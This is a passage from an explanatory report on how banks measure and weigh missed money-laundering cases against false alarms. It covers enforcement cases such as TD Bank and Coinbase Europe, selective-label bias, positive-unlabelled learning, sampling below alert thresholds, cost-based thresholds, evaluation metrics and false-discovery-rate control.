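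TD Bank also largely stopped checking for suspicious activity that its monitoring missed. Reviewing cases just below a threshold can reveal whether it is too high, but from 2018 to 2022 the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. For some scenarios covering high-risk countries, managers approved only threshold changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. The bank wanted to keep costs flat, and every extra alert required a paid review.

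The three networks' laundering went unstopped for different reasons. Da Ying Sze and associates moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021, mostly in cash. Sze sometimes deposited more than $1 million in a day into other people's accounts and bribed staff with gift cards. Branch employees noticed, and internal reports in 2020 repeatedly listed the network's bank cheques as outliers, but the only executive who received these reports did not read them carefully. The bank also filed the cash transaction reports required by law, but more than 500 of them, covering over $400 million, did not name Sze as the person making the transaction, so a search for that name would not have found them.

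A second network used shell companies that claimed to trade in jewellery, diamonds and gold. It moved nearly $120 million in 13 months before TD Bank filed a SAR about it, and the bank did so only after law enforcement alerted it. The third network sent about $39 million to Colombia through cash machine withdrawals, with help from five bank employees. The bank did not identify their role until police arrested one of them in October 2023.

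FinCEN's order describes a later Ponzi scheme in which the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions worth over $300 million between 2018 and 2023. The bank started to report them only after an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021, and at first covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024 it filed a SAR on about 98% of the transactions. Nearly half of the transactions were cheques, which the bank did not monitor, but these were worth only a little over $40 million. The lack of cheque monitoring therefore explains only a small part of the missed value, although some of the rest may have moved through ACH, which the bank did not monitor either.

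### HSBC and Coinbase Europe

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million in December 2021 for failures that lasted from 2010 to 2018. Until 2014 the bank did not properly consider whether its scenarios covered the relevant risks. It failed to test and update their settings, and some thresholds made it almost impossible for a scenario to detect anything suspicious, much like TD Bank's settings for Zelle. HSBC also did not adequately check whether the data entering its systems were accurate and complete.

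In a more recent case, a crypto company's monitoring system was wrongly configured, and a later review measured part of what it had missed. *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2025) reports that the system failed to properly monitor 30.4 million transactions over 12 months. They were worth more than €176 billion and made up about 31% of the company's transactions in that period. The regulator fined Coinbase Europe €21.5 million.

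The company then put the affected transactions through monitoring, which took almost three years and produced 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, or about one for every 11,200 transactions. The suspected crimes included drug trafficking, ransomware and child sexual exploitation. Such counts are rare because companies seldom go back and examine everything they missed. But this count includes only what the repaired process could recognise, so it does not show how much laundering still went undetected.

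### Did weak scoring cause the largest known misses?

In these three cases, the main failures were missing data, absent or disabled scenarios, unreachable thresholds and slow or careless human review. A better scoring model would have done little about the cheques and ACH payments that TD Bank never examined. It might have helped with Zelle, where the payments reached the system but the rules were unsuitable.

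However, enforcement cases are a biased sample of misses. An investigator can prove from a bank's records that it excluded a type of payment from monitoring, and can add up the value of those payments. Proving that a model gave a launderer too low a score is much harder, because someone first has to find out that the customer was laundering money. For the jewellery network at TD Bank, that information came from law enforcement. Without a police investigation, those companies could have remained in the bank's records as ordinary customers.

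## Why can a bank not simply count its misses, and how does it estimate them?

A bank can count its false alarms because analysts review its alerts. Nobody reviews the accounts that raised no alert, so the bank cannot tell a missed launderer from an honest customer and records both as legitimate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) illustrates it with bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant to learn whether that person would fail to appear in court.

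Victims of card fraud reveal many of the cases a bank misses when they complain about payments they never made. Laundering has no direct victim, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* gives this as a reason it can stay undetected for longer.

### What missing labels do to a test

In a simulation, the researcher knows which payments are criminal and can count those the labels miss. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated 1,562,860 instant payments in Germany over 270 days, of which 2,995 were criminal. The criminal payments followed five typologies, each in a standard version and an evasive one that used waiting times, new accounts and amounts below the limits. A criminal payment received a label only if a simulated set of rules flagged it and a simulated investigator agreed. About 430 of the criminal payments, or 14.5%, met both conditions. Any payment the rules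 did not flag went into the data as legitimate.

Abolfadl then tested several models on 303,129 payments, 44 of which had a confirmed criminal label. With 200 alerts a day, the best model flagged 40 of the 44, a recall of 90.9%. But if crime was as common in the test period as in the whole simulation, the period contained about 580 criminal payments, more than 500 of which had no confirmed label. Any of these that the model flagged counted as false alarms. Depending on how many it flagged, its true recall could be anywhere from 7% to 99%.

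The same thing happens at the invented bank with 1,000,000 accounts, which flags 2,000, catches 500 launderers and misses 500. Its records label the missed launderers as legitimate, so they list 500 launderers and 999,500 legitimate accounts. Only about one in 2,000 of the "legitimate" labels is wrong, but half of the launderers have one of those wrong labels.

The current system has a recall of 100% on these records, because the only launderers identified in them are those it caught. Suppose a new model flags 450 of the 500 known launderers and 50 of the 500 unknown ones. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 50%. The test also counts the 50 new discoveries as false alarms, although they are the best reason to adopt the model.

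### How a new model inherits old blind spots

Missing labels also change what a model learns. Let p(x) be the probability that an account with features x is illicit, and c(x) the probability that an illicit account with those features receives a label. If honest customers never receive an illicit label, a well-trained model estimates the product:

score(x) = c(x) · p(x)

If c is 50% for every kind of account, all scores are half as high as they should be. This does little harm, because the accounts stay in the right order and the bank can lower its threshold.

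The order changes when c varies. For example, 25% of the accounts with one pattern might be illicit, and the old rules might catch 60% of those. With a second pattern, 40% might be illicit, but the rules might catch only 10% of them. The model would then score the first group 15% and the second 4%, although the second is riskier. If the rules never flag a pattern, c is zero and so is the score, however much laundering the pattern involves. A model trained on TD Bank's past alerts would have had almost no examples of laundering through the cheques that the bank did not monitor.

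In Abolfadl's simulation, evasive schemes received confirmed labels at roughly half the rate of standard ones, so a model trained on those labels would tend to underrate evasive schemes. The rules used by real banks have a similar bias towards familiar schemes. Maastricht University's *Beyond Red Flags* (2026) notes that warning signs typically come from historical cases, so they lag behind new methods. Replacing the rules with a model does not remove the problem, because the model's alerts then determine which accounts analysts review and label next.

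*AMLgentex* describes an experiment with 100,000 simulated accounts, 1,850 of them involved in laundering, in which all the models did worse as the share of labelled accounts fell. Two of the graph neural networks performed best overall and gained the most from extra labels, while the other models gained only modestly.

### Why a SAR is not proof of crime

The positive labels contain errors too. Ideally, a model would learn from cases confirmed in court, but *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of laundering through insurance, notes that these are rare and that most models learn to predict SARs instead. The *AMLgentex* researchers, many of whom work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, write that SARs often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) says banks over-report because a miss costs them more than a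 false alarm.

A bank can label customers by whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank filed a SAR or whether it ended the relationship. The Dutch Banking Association says that none of these labels is a gold standard and that the later ones are not necessarily more accurate.

Analysts often misjudge alerts, and therefore disagree with each other. A case study added in 2026 to *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) covers 1,000 real alerts from a financial institution. Each alert had a reference answer, and 19.2% deserved escalation. Junior investigators matched the reference answer on 74.7% of alerts on average, and individuals ranged from 64.1% to 85.0%. Senior investigators averaged 84.0%, ranging from 68.4% to 89.5%. Closing every alert without reading it would have been right 80.8% of the time, more often than the average junior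 investigator was.

The study gives one accuracy figure per investigator and does not separate wrong closures from wrong escalations. If the seniors were equally accurate on both kinds of alert, they would close about 31 of the 192 alerts that should have been escalated and escalate about 129 of the 808 that should have been closed. About 44% of their escalations would then be mistakes. Two seniors who made errors independently would agree on about 73% of alerts.

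Several opinions are better than one if the analysts make different mistakes. In simulations based on the senior analysts' accuracy, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis kept adding votes until one answer led by three. The result was correct 98.6% of the time and took an average of 4.4 votes per alert. They also simulated reviewers who were right 75% of the time. With independent votes, a lead of three was correct in 96.0% of cases, but this fell to 88.4% when each vote had a 30% chance of copying the previous one. Analysts at the same bank share training and look for the same warning signs, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

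*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) adds weaker evidence of disagreement, from raters who were grading language models' reasoning rather than reviewing alerts. Two anti-money-laundering practitioners and a language-technology researcher judged 28 pieces of reasoning. On one step, the junior practitioner approved 96.4% and the senior 67.9%. Agreement among the three was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.10 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

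### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unflagged accounts as a mixture of honest customers and undiscovered launderers. As the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains, an account may lack a label because it is legitimate or because the labelling process did not select it. The data alone do not show which reason applies, so the method needs an assumption about how accounts are labelled, how laundering accounts differ from honest ones, or both.

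A common assumption is that the labelled cases are "selected completely at random". *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) defines this as every illicit case having the same probability c of being labelled. The known launderers are then a random sample of all launderers, and dividing their number by c gives the total. If the invented bank knew that c was 50%, it could infer from its 500 known launderers that there were 1,000 in total. But it does not know c, and needs further assumptions to estimate it from the same data.

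Wu, Yan and Chen (2026), in *MINT*, applied positive-unlabelled learning to three months of transfers from a financial institution, with 1.8 million accounts and 1,004 that experts had identified as illicit. Let ℓ⁺ be the loss for an account if it is illicit, ℓ⁻ the loss if it is legitimate, and π the assumed share of illicit accounts. The model minimises

average of ℓ⁺ over labelled accounts + average of [π ℓ⁺ + (1 − π) ℓ⁻] over unlabelled accounts

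Every unlabelled account therefore counts as a small fraction π illicit and the rest legitimate. This keeps the model from being overconfident that undiscovered launderers are honest, but it does not identify them. If a pattern appears in a share a of the labelled accounts and a share b of the unlabelled ones, an ideal model gives it a score of (a + πb)/(a + b). Changing π changes the scores but not their order, because patterns with a higher ratio of a to b always rank higher. A launderer whose behaviour resembles none of the known cases therefore stays near the bottom of the ranking.

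The loss could still improve the ranking when data are limited. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of removing several parts of their model, but not of replacing this loss with an ordinary one, so the contribution of this loss is unclear. Their test on the bank data also depends on the experts' investigations, so finding a launderer whom the experts missed cannot improve the model's score.

The assumption of random selection is unlikely to hold for laundering, because rules select cases for being large, fast or otherwise conspicuous. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled cases are often the more obvious ones. In Abolfadl's simulation, 14.5% of criminal payments were labelled. If standard and evasive payments were equally common, labelling rates of about 19% for standard payments and 10% for evasive ones would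 produce that overall figure. A bank that knew only the 19% rate and applied it to all 430 or so labelled payments would estimate about 2,250 criminal payments, a quarter fewer than the true 2,995.

Bekker and colleagues developed a method that lets the chance of a label vary from case to case, and found that it improved classifiers even without full knowledge of how the labels had been selected. However, a bank cannot correct for a group that it never examines. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that many corrections require every case to have some chance of entering the labelled data, an assumption that is rarely reasonable under selective labels. To learn about accounts that its rules never flag, a bank has to review some of them.

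### Recall of earlier SARs

The easiest estimate uses cases the bank already has. When a model is to replace an existing control, the Dutch Banking Association suggests measuring what share of the earlier SAR cases the model finds, and calls this partial recall. The new model in the example flags 450 of the 500 known launderers, so its partial recall is 90%, and switching to it would lose about 10% of what the old system caught. The model's overall recall remains unknown. It could be anywhere from 45%, if the model found none of the 500 unknown launderers, to 95%, if it found them all.

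Cases the bank learned of in other ways, such as from a police inquiry or a tip from branch staff, make a fairer test because finding them did not depend on an alert. If the system had already flagged 18 of 40 such customers, its recall on them would be 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%. But police probably focus on large networks and serious crimes, and branch staff are more likely to notice cash than online transfers, so recall on other kinds of laundering could be quite different.

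### Random sampling below the line

In below-the-line sampling, analysts review accounts that scored under the threshold. If these accounts are chosen at random, the bank can estimate an upper limit on the number of misses without assuming that undiscovered launderers resemble known ones, but analysts have to review many accounts.

The invented bank has 998,000 unflagged accounts, 500 of which belong to launderers. That is one in 1,996. If analysts review 300 at random, they will find 0.15 launderers on average, and the probability that they find none is

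(1 − 500/998,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A clean sample is therefore likely even though the bank misses half of its launderers, so it proves little. The 95% upper bound on the share of launderers, q, is the value at which n reviews would all be clean only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n. For 300 reviews, the bound is about 1%, or 9,980 missed accounts. With 500 launderers caught, recall could be as low as 5%.

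| Reviews, all clean | Upper bound on missed launderers | Lowest recall compatible with the result | Chance of a clean sample if 500 are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,980 | 5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 2,994 | 14% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 998 | 33% | 22% |
| 6,000 | 499 | 50% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 83% | almost 0% |

To rule out more than 500 misses, a bank needs about 6,000 reviews that find no launderers. At the review speed that Nahimana and Gaba assumed, these would take one analyst 333 working days. If the bank had missed 500 launderers, the reviews would uncover three on average, so a clean result would be unlikely. The bank has a good chance of a clean result only if it missed far fewer. With 50 misses, the chance is about 74%.

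Finding one launderer in a small sample is hardly more informative than finding none. If the bank found one among 300 accounts, it would estimate 3,327 among 998,000, nearly seven times the true number. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, the bank would need to find around 96 launderers, which means reviewing about 192,000 accounts.

These calculations assume that analysts always recognise a launderer and never suspect an honest customer. The Dutch Banking Association warns that banks often review sampled cases in a simplified way, for instance without contacting the customer. If analysts recognise only half of the launderers in such reviews, the upper bound doubles, and ruling out more than 500 misses takes 12,000 clean reviews. False suspicions make the estimate too high. If analysts wrongly suspect 1% of honest customers, 300 reviews will produce three false discoveries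 on average, twenty times the expected number of real ones. The bank therefore needs a careful second review of every suspected case.

### What sampling near the threshold gains

A bank can find more launderers per review by sampling the highest-scoring accounts that did not trigger an alert. In the earlier invented example, the bank would have flagged 10,790 accounts and caught 800 launderers at the lower threshold. So 300 of the 500 launderers it now misses are among the 8,790 accounts just below its current threshold, and 3.4% of those accounts are illicit.

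A random sample of 300 from this group would find about ten launderers and would almost never find none. If it found ten, the 95% confidence interval for the number of launderers in the whole group would be about 140 to 530. That range is precise enough to help the bank decide whether to lower the threshold or hire more analysts. TD Bank largely lacked this information because it left nearly all of its thresholds untested.

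Banks that use simple rules have another reason to look just below the limit. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of data from a Danish bank, explains that launderers who know an alert threshold have an incentive to stay slightly under it, because this lets them avoid the alert while making the fewest transactions. A bank with a €10,000 rule should therefore look at deposits of €9,500. Launderers cannot see a model's scores, so staying just below its threshold is harder.

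The other 200 missed launderers are spread over 989,210 accounts with lower scores. A sample near the threshold contains none of them. Reviewing 300 extra accounts from the lower group would also find none 94% of the time, which would leave an upper bound of almost 9,900 misses in that group. Sampling near the threshold therefore hardly reduces the uncertainty about total recall. It is also least likely to reveal the inherited blind spots, since the model gives those accounts very low scores.

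A compromise is to review high-scoring accounts often and low-scoring ones rarely. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes this for insurance claims, giving even the lowest-ranked claims some chance of selection. The insurer detects less fraud immediately but learns about new types. Such reviews would also give a bank labels that do not depend entirely on its old rules.

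To estimate its misses, the bank weights each launderer it finds by the number of accounts that the reviewed account represents. If it reviews 300 accounts in each group, a launderer near the threshold counts as 29 misses and one in the lower group counts as 3,297. Finding a single launderer in the lower group could raise the estimate from 300 misses to about 3,600, so the estimate can vary widely from one sample to the next.

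### Extending the score curve

The Dutch Banking Association also mentions extrapolation of the score curve. The bank has reviewed the alerts above the threshold, so it can measure how the share of real cases falls as the score falls. It then extends that trend to the accounts below the threshold. This needs no further reviews, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

Suppose the invented bank's 1,000 highest-scoring accounts contain 350 launderers and the next 1,000 contain 150. One way to estimate the rest is to multiply by the same factor, 150/350, for each further 1,000 accounts. That would give 64 launderers in the next group, then 28, then 12, and about 112 below the threshold in total, so recall would be 82%.

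Another reasonable curve assumes that the total found grows by the same percentage whenever the number of reviewed accounts doubles. The total rose from 350 to 500, or by 43%, when the number of accounts doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. If that continued through all 1,000,000 accounts, the bank would have missed about 11,700 launderers and its recall would be 4%. The true number of misses in the example is 500, yet both curves fit the bank's two data points perfectly. Below-the-line reviews can help choose between the two curves, but mainly near the threshold, where launderers are common enough to find.

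In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Laundromats*, van de Pol (2023) tested a more elaborate way to extend what a bank knows from its alerts. The aim was to find out how well a model trained on past alerts could help Dutch banks estimate the miss rate of their rules among transactions that nobody had reviewed. Interviews with seven specialists and a literature review provided information on laundering methods and the thresholds in existing systems. Van de Pol then trained eight types of classifier, with and without measures to compensate for the rarity of laundering, on two synthetic datasets of 180 million transactions each, one with more laundering than the other.

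The estimated miss rates ranged from 15.6% to 64.9%, all below the actual rates, which ranged from 72.9% to 98.8%. The classifiers had more difficulty when laundering was rarer. The estimates were probably low because the classifiers learned from transactions that had exceeded the rules' limits, and then failed to recognise laundering that stayed under them. The transactions were synthetic, so the study does not show how much laundering Dutch banks actually miss. But it suggests that a bank should be wary of a low estimate of its miss rate from a model trained only on its own alerts.

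### Planted cases and later review

A bank can also plant artificial laundering in its test data and count how much the system flags. Because the bank knows which cases it planted, it can count the misses for each typology separately. If the system flags 90 of 100 planted structuring schemes but only 20 of 100 cycles, the bank knows to improve its detection of cycles first. Planted cases are especially good at exposing broken settings. At TD Bank, a test customer who made the largest Zelle payments the bank allowed would probably have shown at once that the scenarios could not raise an alert.

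However, the bank cannot convert the results into a miss rate for real laundering without knowing how common each scheme is among actual launderers, including schemes that nobody thought to plant. The planted schemes may also be easier to separate from normal payments than real ones are, as acknowledged by Abolfadl, who designed both the simulated crimes and the detector.

Finally, if a customer later turns out to be a launderer, the bank can check whether its system flagged that customer at the time. It can also run old transactions through a better system, as Coinbase Europe did after repairing its monitoring.

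Apparent false alarms can also turn out to be correct later. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules. Analysts found that flagged accounts with little suspicious money often showed harmful activity within a few weeks. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that, in a case of fraud on an online platform, many flagged users were not on the police list at first, but the platform later banned them in connection with other fraud cases. A test at the earlier date would have counted these correct flags as errors.

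Later review finds only the laundering that eventually comes to light, which can take years. The most recent transactions therefore look cleaner than they are, and a bank that compares this year's known misses with those from five years ago may mistake the delay in discovery for an improvement.

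## How are missed cases weighed against false alarms?

Even a bank that knew how many launderers it missed would have to decide how many extra false alarms to accept to catch one more. Decision theory offers a simple rule for this, but applying it requires a numerical estimate of the harm a miss causes.

### The cost rule

Suppose an account has a probability p of being illicit. Flagging it costs C_FP if the customer is honest, and ignoring it costs C_FN if the customer is a launderer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP and ignoring one of p · C_FN, so the bank should flag the account when

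p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP, or p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a review costs €50 and a missed case costs €10,000, the cut-off is a 50/10,050, or about 0.5%, probability of money laundering. The bank should therefore review an account even if 199 out of 200 such alerts are false.

This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing a real launderer. Including that cost, also €50, raises the cut-off only from 0.498% to 0.5%. Analysts' mistakes have a larger effect. If analysts wrongly close three in ten alerts on launderers, reviewing a launderer saves €7,000 on average instead of €10,000, and the cut-off rises to 0.7%.

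*ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of financial risk detection, points out that the rule works only if one in 200 accounts with a score of 0.5% is actually illicit. For a model trained with illicit accounts weighted 999 to 1, a score of 0.5% would correspond to a true probability of about one in 200,000. A bank that applied the cut-off to those scores would flag almost everyone.

One way around the problem is to try every threshold on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *SecureBank* (2025) did this for fraud, setting the cost of a miss at 50 times that of a false alarm. The formula gives a threshold of about 2% for that ratio, but the lowest-cost threshold was a score of 0.9991, which suggests that the scores were far too high to be probabilities. At that threshold, the system caught 85 of 98 frauds in the validation data and raised 34 false alarms. But a threshold found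 this way is valid only for the costs and prevalence it was tuned on. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that calibrated scores let the user work out a new threshold when either changes.

### What does a miss cost?

A missed case costs a bank nothing until someone discovers it. The €21.5 million fine on Coinbase Europe comes to about €7,900 for each of the 2,708 suspicious transactions it reported late, but the fine was for faulty monitoring in general. The harm to society depends on the crime involved, and the amount of money is a poor indicator of that harm. Takáts (2006), in the working-paper version of *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, contrasts $7 billion in Russian funds laundered through the Bank of New York with the $0.5 million that terrorists transferred for the attacks of 11 September 2001.

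The probability cut-off for reviewing a customer depends heavily on the cost of a missed case, which is unknown. The cut-off is 4.8% if a miss costs €1,000 and 0.05% if it costs €100,000. If 0.1% of customers launder money, the higher cost would justify reviewing a customer about whom the bank knows nothing, because 0.1% is already above the cut-off.

Any threshold implies a price for missing a launderer, even if the bank has never stated one. The invented bank with 1,000,000 accounts could lower its threshold and catch 300 more launderers with 8,790 more reviews. At €50 each, the reviews would cost about €440,000, or €1,465 per extra launderer. If the bank decides this is too expensive, it is valuing a miss at less than €1,465. If it requires a new model to catch every earlier SAR case, it is treating a miss among those cases as unacceptable, however much the reviews cost.

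### How common measures mislead

The table applies the prices of €50 and €10,000 to the same bank.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts at all | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% | €10.0 million |
| High | 500 | about 1,500 | 99.8% | 33% | €5.1 million |
| Low | 200 | 9,990 | 99.0% | 14% | €2.5 million |

As in the earlier examples, a bank that flags nothing scores best on accuracy, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. F1 is highest at the high threshold, which costs twice as much as the low one. The threshold with the highest F1 is the cheapest only by coincidence, because F1 does not include costs.

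ROC-AUC and PR-AUC average over all thresholds, so neither requires choosing one. ROC-AUC can be very high even when most alerts are wrong. A false-alarm rate of 1% hardly lowers it, but at this bank that rate means 9,990 false alarms. Many researchers, including Nahimana and Gaba in their August 2026 study of mobile money, therefore prefer PR-AUC when positive cases are rare.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the rarity of positive cases is not a reason to prefer PR-AUC to ROC-AUC. They prove that when a launderer is ranked just below a legitimate account, swapping the two raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more near the top. For example, if a dataset contains a single launderer, moving that account from second place to first raises PR-AUC from 0.5 to 1, while moving it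 from 1,001st to 1,000th adds only 0.000001. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the model, and that when missed cases do serious harm, the measure should give more weight to mistakes at low scores.

A bank that can review only a small number of alerts has some reason to care most about the top of the ranking. But if it reviews the top 2,000 accounts, their order barely matters, and a better ranking catches another launderer only if it moves that launderer's account into the top 2,000. Neither measure takes account of where this cutoff falls.

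### One set of models, several winners

Nahimana and Gaba also report measures closer to an analyst's work. Recall at fixed precision is the share of laundering caught when about 90% of alerts are correct. Recall in the top K% is the share caught if analysts review that part of the ranking. Alerts per 10,000 transactions measures the workload at the 90% precision threshold. The test data are the same simulated transactions as before.

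| Model | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Recall at about 90% precision | Recall in top 1% | Recall in top 5% | Alerts per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.012 | 0.35% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 0.04 |
| Random forest | 0.695 | 0.040 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 20.7% | 0.44 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.790 | 0.047 | 3.8% | 13.9% | 34.2% | 0.51 |
| Combination of six detectors | 0.786 | 0.048 | 3.5% | 12.6% | 34.1% | 0.46 |

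The random forest has more than three times the PR-AUC of logistic regression, and at 90% precision it catches 56 laundering transactions, while logistic regression catches 6. But if analysts review the 5% of transactions that each model ranks as most suspicious, logistic regression catches about 455 laundering transactions and the random forest only about 351. A provider that chose the random forest for its PR-AUC and then reviewed 5% of transactions would therefore miss about 100 more laundering transactions than it would with logistic regression.

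The combination of six detectors has the highest PR-AUC by a tiny margin, but at the strict threshold it catches 59 transactions, while gradient boosting alone catches 64. Nahimana and Gaba recommend using gradient boosting and showing analysts the other scores as supporting evidence.

The operational measures can mislead too. Recall at fixed precision may rest on very few alerts. Logistic regression, for example, raised only six, all correct. The threshold also comes from earlier data, so the target precision is not guaranteed, and gradient boosting achieved 88.9% precision instead of 90%. Recall in the top K% doesn't show that the workload grows with the number of transactions. Calculating it also involves ranking the whole test period at once, while analysts have to choose each day's cases without seeing later ones.

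The number of alerts per 10,000 transactions doesn't measure how many of those alerts are correct. Nahimana and Gaba set three anomaly detectors to raise about one alert per 10,000 transactions. The isolation forest raised about 128 alerts and found one laundering transaction. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal transactions and flags those it reproduces badly, raised about 161 alerts and found 43.

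The cost rule gives a different result, favouring review of the top 5% over the top 1% if a miss costs €10,000. The change adds about 57,000 reviews and catches 344 more laundering transactions, or 0.6% of the added reviews, which is above the 0.5% cut-off. But at 5 million transactions a day, reviewing 5% would take nearly 14,000 analysts. A provider that finds this absurd must either assign a lower cost to a miss or find a cheaper kind of review.

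Nahimana and Gaba propose cheaper reviews for part of the queue. In their illustrative scheme, about 20 transactions in 10,000 get a quick check of the customer's history, about 3 get a full case review, and 0.5 go straight to a decision on whether to file a report. If a quick check costs €5, the cut-off for it is only 0.05%, but quick checks miss more cases, which raises the cut-off.

None of these measures shows how much money the model missed. At the strict threshold, 1,034 of the 1,633 missed transactions were between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units, and 51 were for 50,000 or more. The model caught only 64 transactions in total, so even if all 64 were for 50,000 or more, its recall in that group would be about 56%. Nahimana and Gaba's own numbers therefore do not support their conclusion that the model catches high-value laundering reliably.

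### Controlling the share of false alarms

A bank can also limit false alarms directly by capping the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alerts that are false. An FDR of 40% means a precision of about 60%. The FDR can be much higher than the false-alarm rate. At the invented bank's high threshold, the false-alarm rate is 0.15% but the FDR is 75%.

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2025), in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection*, controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) on anonymised data from real companies. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to turn three months of each company's transactions into a list of numbers. They trained it without laundering labels, using contrastive learning to make the numbers similar for companies with similar summary features and different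 for dissimilar companies. A logistic regression trained on labelled companies then converted the numbers into a score.

To set the threshold, Guéneau and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method:

1. For each company, calculate the share of legitimate companies that score higher. This is its p-value, and a small one means that few legitimate companies look as suspicious.
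2. Sort the N companies from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Choose a limit α for the FDR, and compare the i-th p-value with iα/N.
4. Find the largest i at which the p-value is no higher than iα/N, and flag the first i companies.

With 2,305 companies and a 40% limit on the share of false alarms among those flagged, the company with the 20th-lowest p-value is flagged if that value is at most 20 × 0.4 / 2,305, or 0.35%. If nearly all companies are legitimate, about eight of the 2,305 would have p-values that low by chance, making 40% of the 20 flagged companies false alarms. The limit holds on average, not for every batch of alerts, and assumes that the p-values are independent and accurate.

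About 116 of the 2,305 companies in the test set (5%) had a laundering label. The next table shows results for the transformer with logistic regression, averaged over several runs.

| FDR limit | Launderers caught | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.5 | 28% |
| 60% | 54.8 | 53% |
| 40% | 23.6 | 80% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 99% |

The transformer did better than the alternatives. At a limit of 40%, it caught 23.6 ± 12.8 launderers, compared with 8.5 for an older type of sequence network and one for gradient boosting on summary features. But its results varied widely between runs, and a strict limit on false alarms left almost all launderers undetected.

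Guéneau and colleagues included a higher proportion of launderers than in the full data, because otherwise every model might have done too badly to compare. If 0.1% of companies were launderers, the threshold that gave 60% precision in their sample would give only about 3%. Keeping 60% precision would then require a much higher threshold, which would miss even more launderers.

A second, lower threshold clears the least suspicious companies without review. Here the FDR is the share of launderers among the cleared companies. The last column of this table shows how many launderers the bank would clear if errors reached the limit.

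| FDR limit | Legitimate companies cleared | Launderers cleared at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,118 (97%) | about 66 (56%) |
| 2% | 1,933 (88%) | about 39 (34%) |
| 1% | 1,188 (54%) | about 12 (10%) |

If 3% of the companies a bank clears are launderers, it could be letting more than half of the launderers through, since clearing every company would give an error rate of only 5%. At a bank where 0.1% of customers are launderers, clearing everyone would meet even the 1% limit. A bank that wants to limit misses should therefore set its limit on the share of launderers it clears instead of on this error rate.

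Missing labels weaken the guarantee further. Guéneau and colleagues count a company as legitimate if nobody has detected it laundering money. If undiscovered launderers tend to have low scores, judging by the known ones makes the low-scoring group look safer than it is, and the procedure clears too many companies. Undiscovered launderers with high scores raise the p-values of other suspicious companies, so the procedure flags too few.

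### When fines lead to too many reports

Banks also respond to fines, which they face for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an honest customer. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how high fines can make banks report so much that the reports become useless.

In the 2006 working paper's version of the model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is suspicious. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, at a further cost. The authorities see only whether the bank files a report, not how strong its suspicion was, and use this to decide how thoroughly to investigate. If they prove laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

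To see what happens as the fine rises, suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transfer then has a 0.11% chance of being laundering if the signal is reassuring and an 8.3% chance if it is suspicious. Examining a transfer costs €10, reporting it costs €100, and the authorities uncover 10% of unreported laundering.

- Below about €23,000, the fine is too low to make monitoring worthwhile.
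- Between about €23,000 and €892,000, the bank monitors and reports only the suspicious transfers.
- Above €892,000, the expected fine on a transfer with a reassuring signal (0.11% × 10% × the fine) exceeds the €100 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything.

If the bank reports everything, the authorities learn nothing from a report. In the model, they prosecute no more laundering than they would without any reports, and society still pays for the monitoring and paperwork. The bank is following the cost rule correctly, but the cost it assigns to a false alarm doesn't include how much each needless report reduces the value of all the others.

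Takáts suggests lower fines, periods without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then investigate more, which makes the same fine more threatening. Takáts warned that technology could worsen over-reporting by making reports cheaper to file, because the cost of paperwork would no longer act like a fee. This concern applies to systems that draft SARs automatically.

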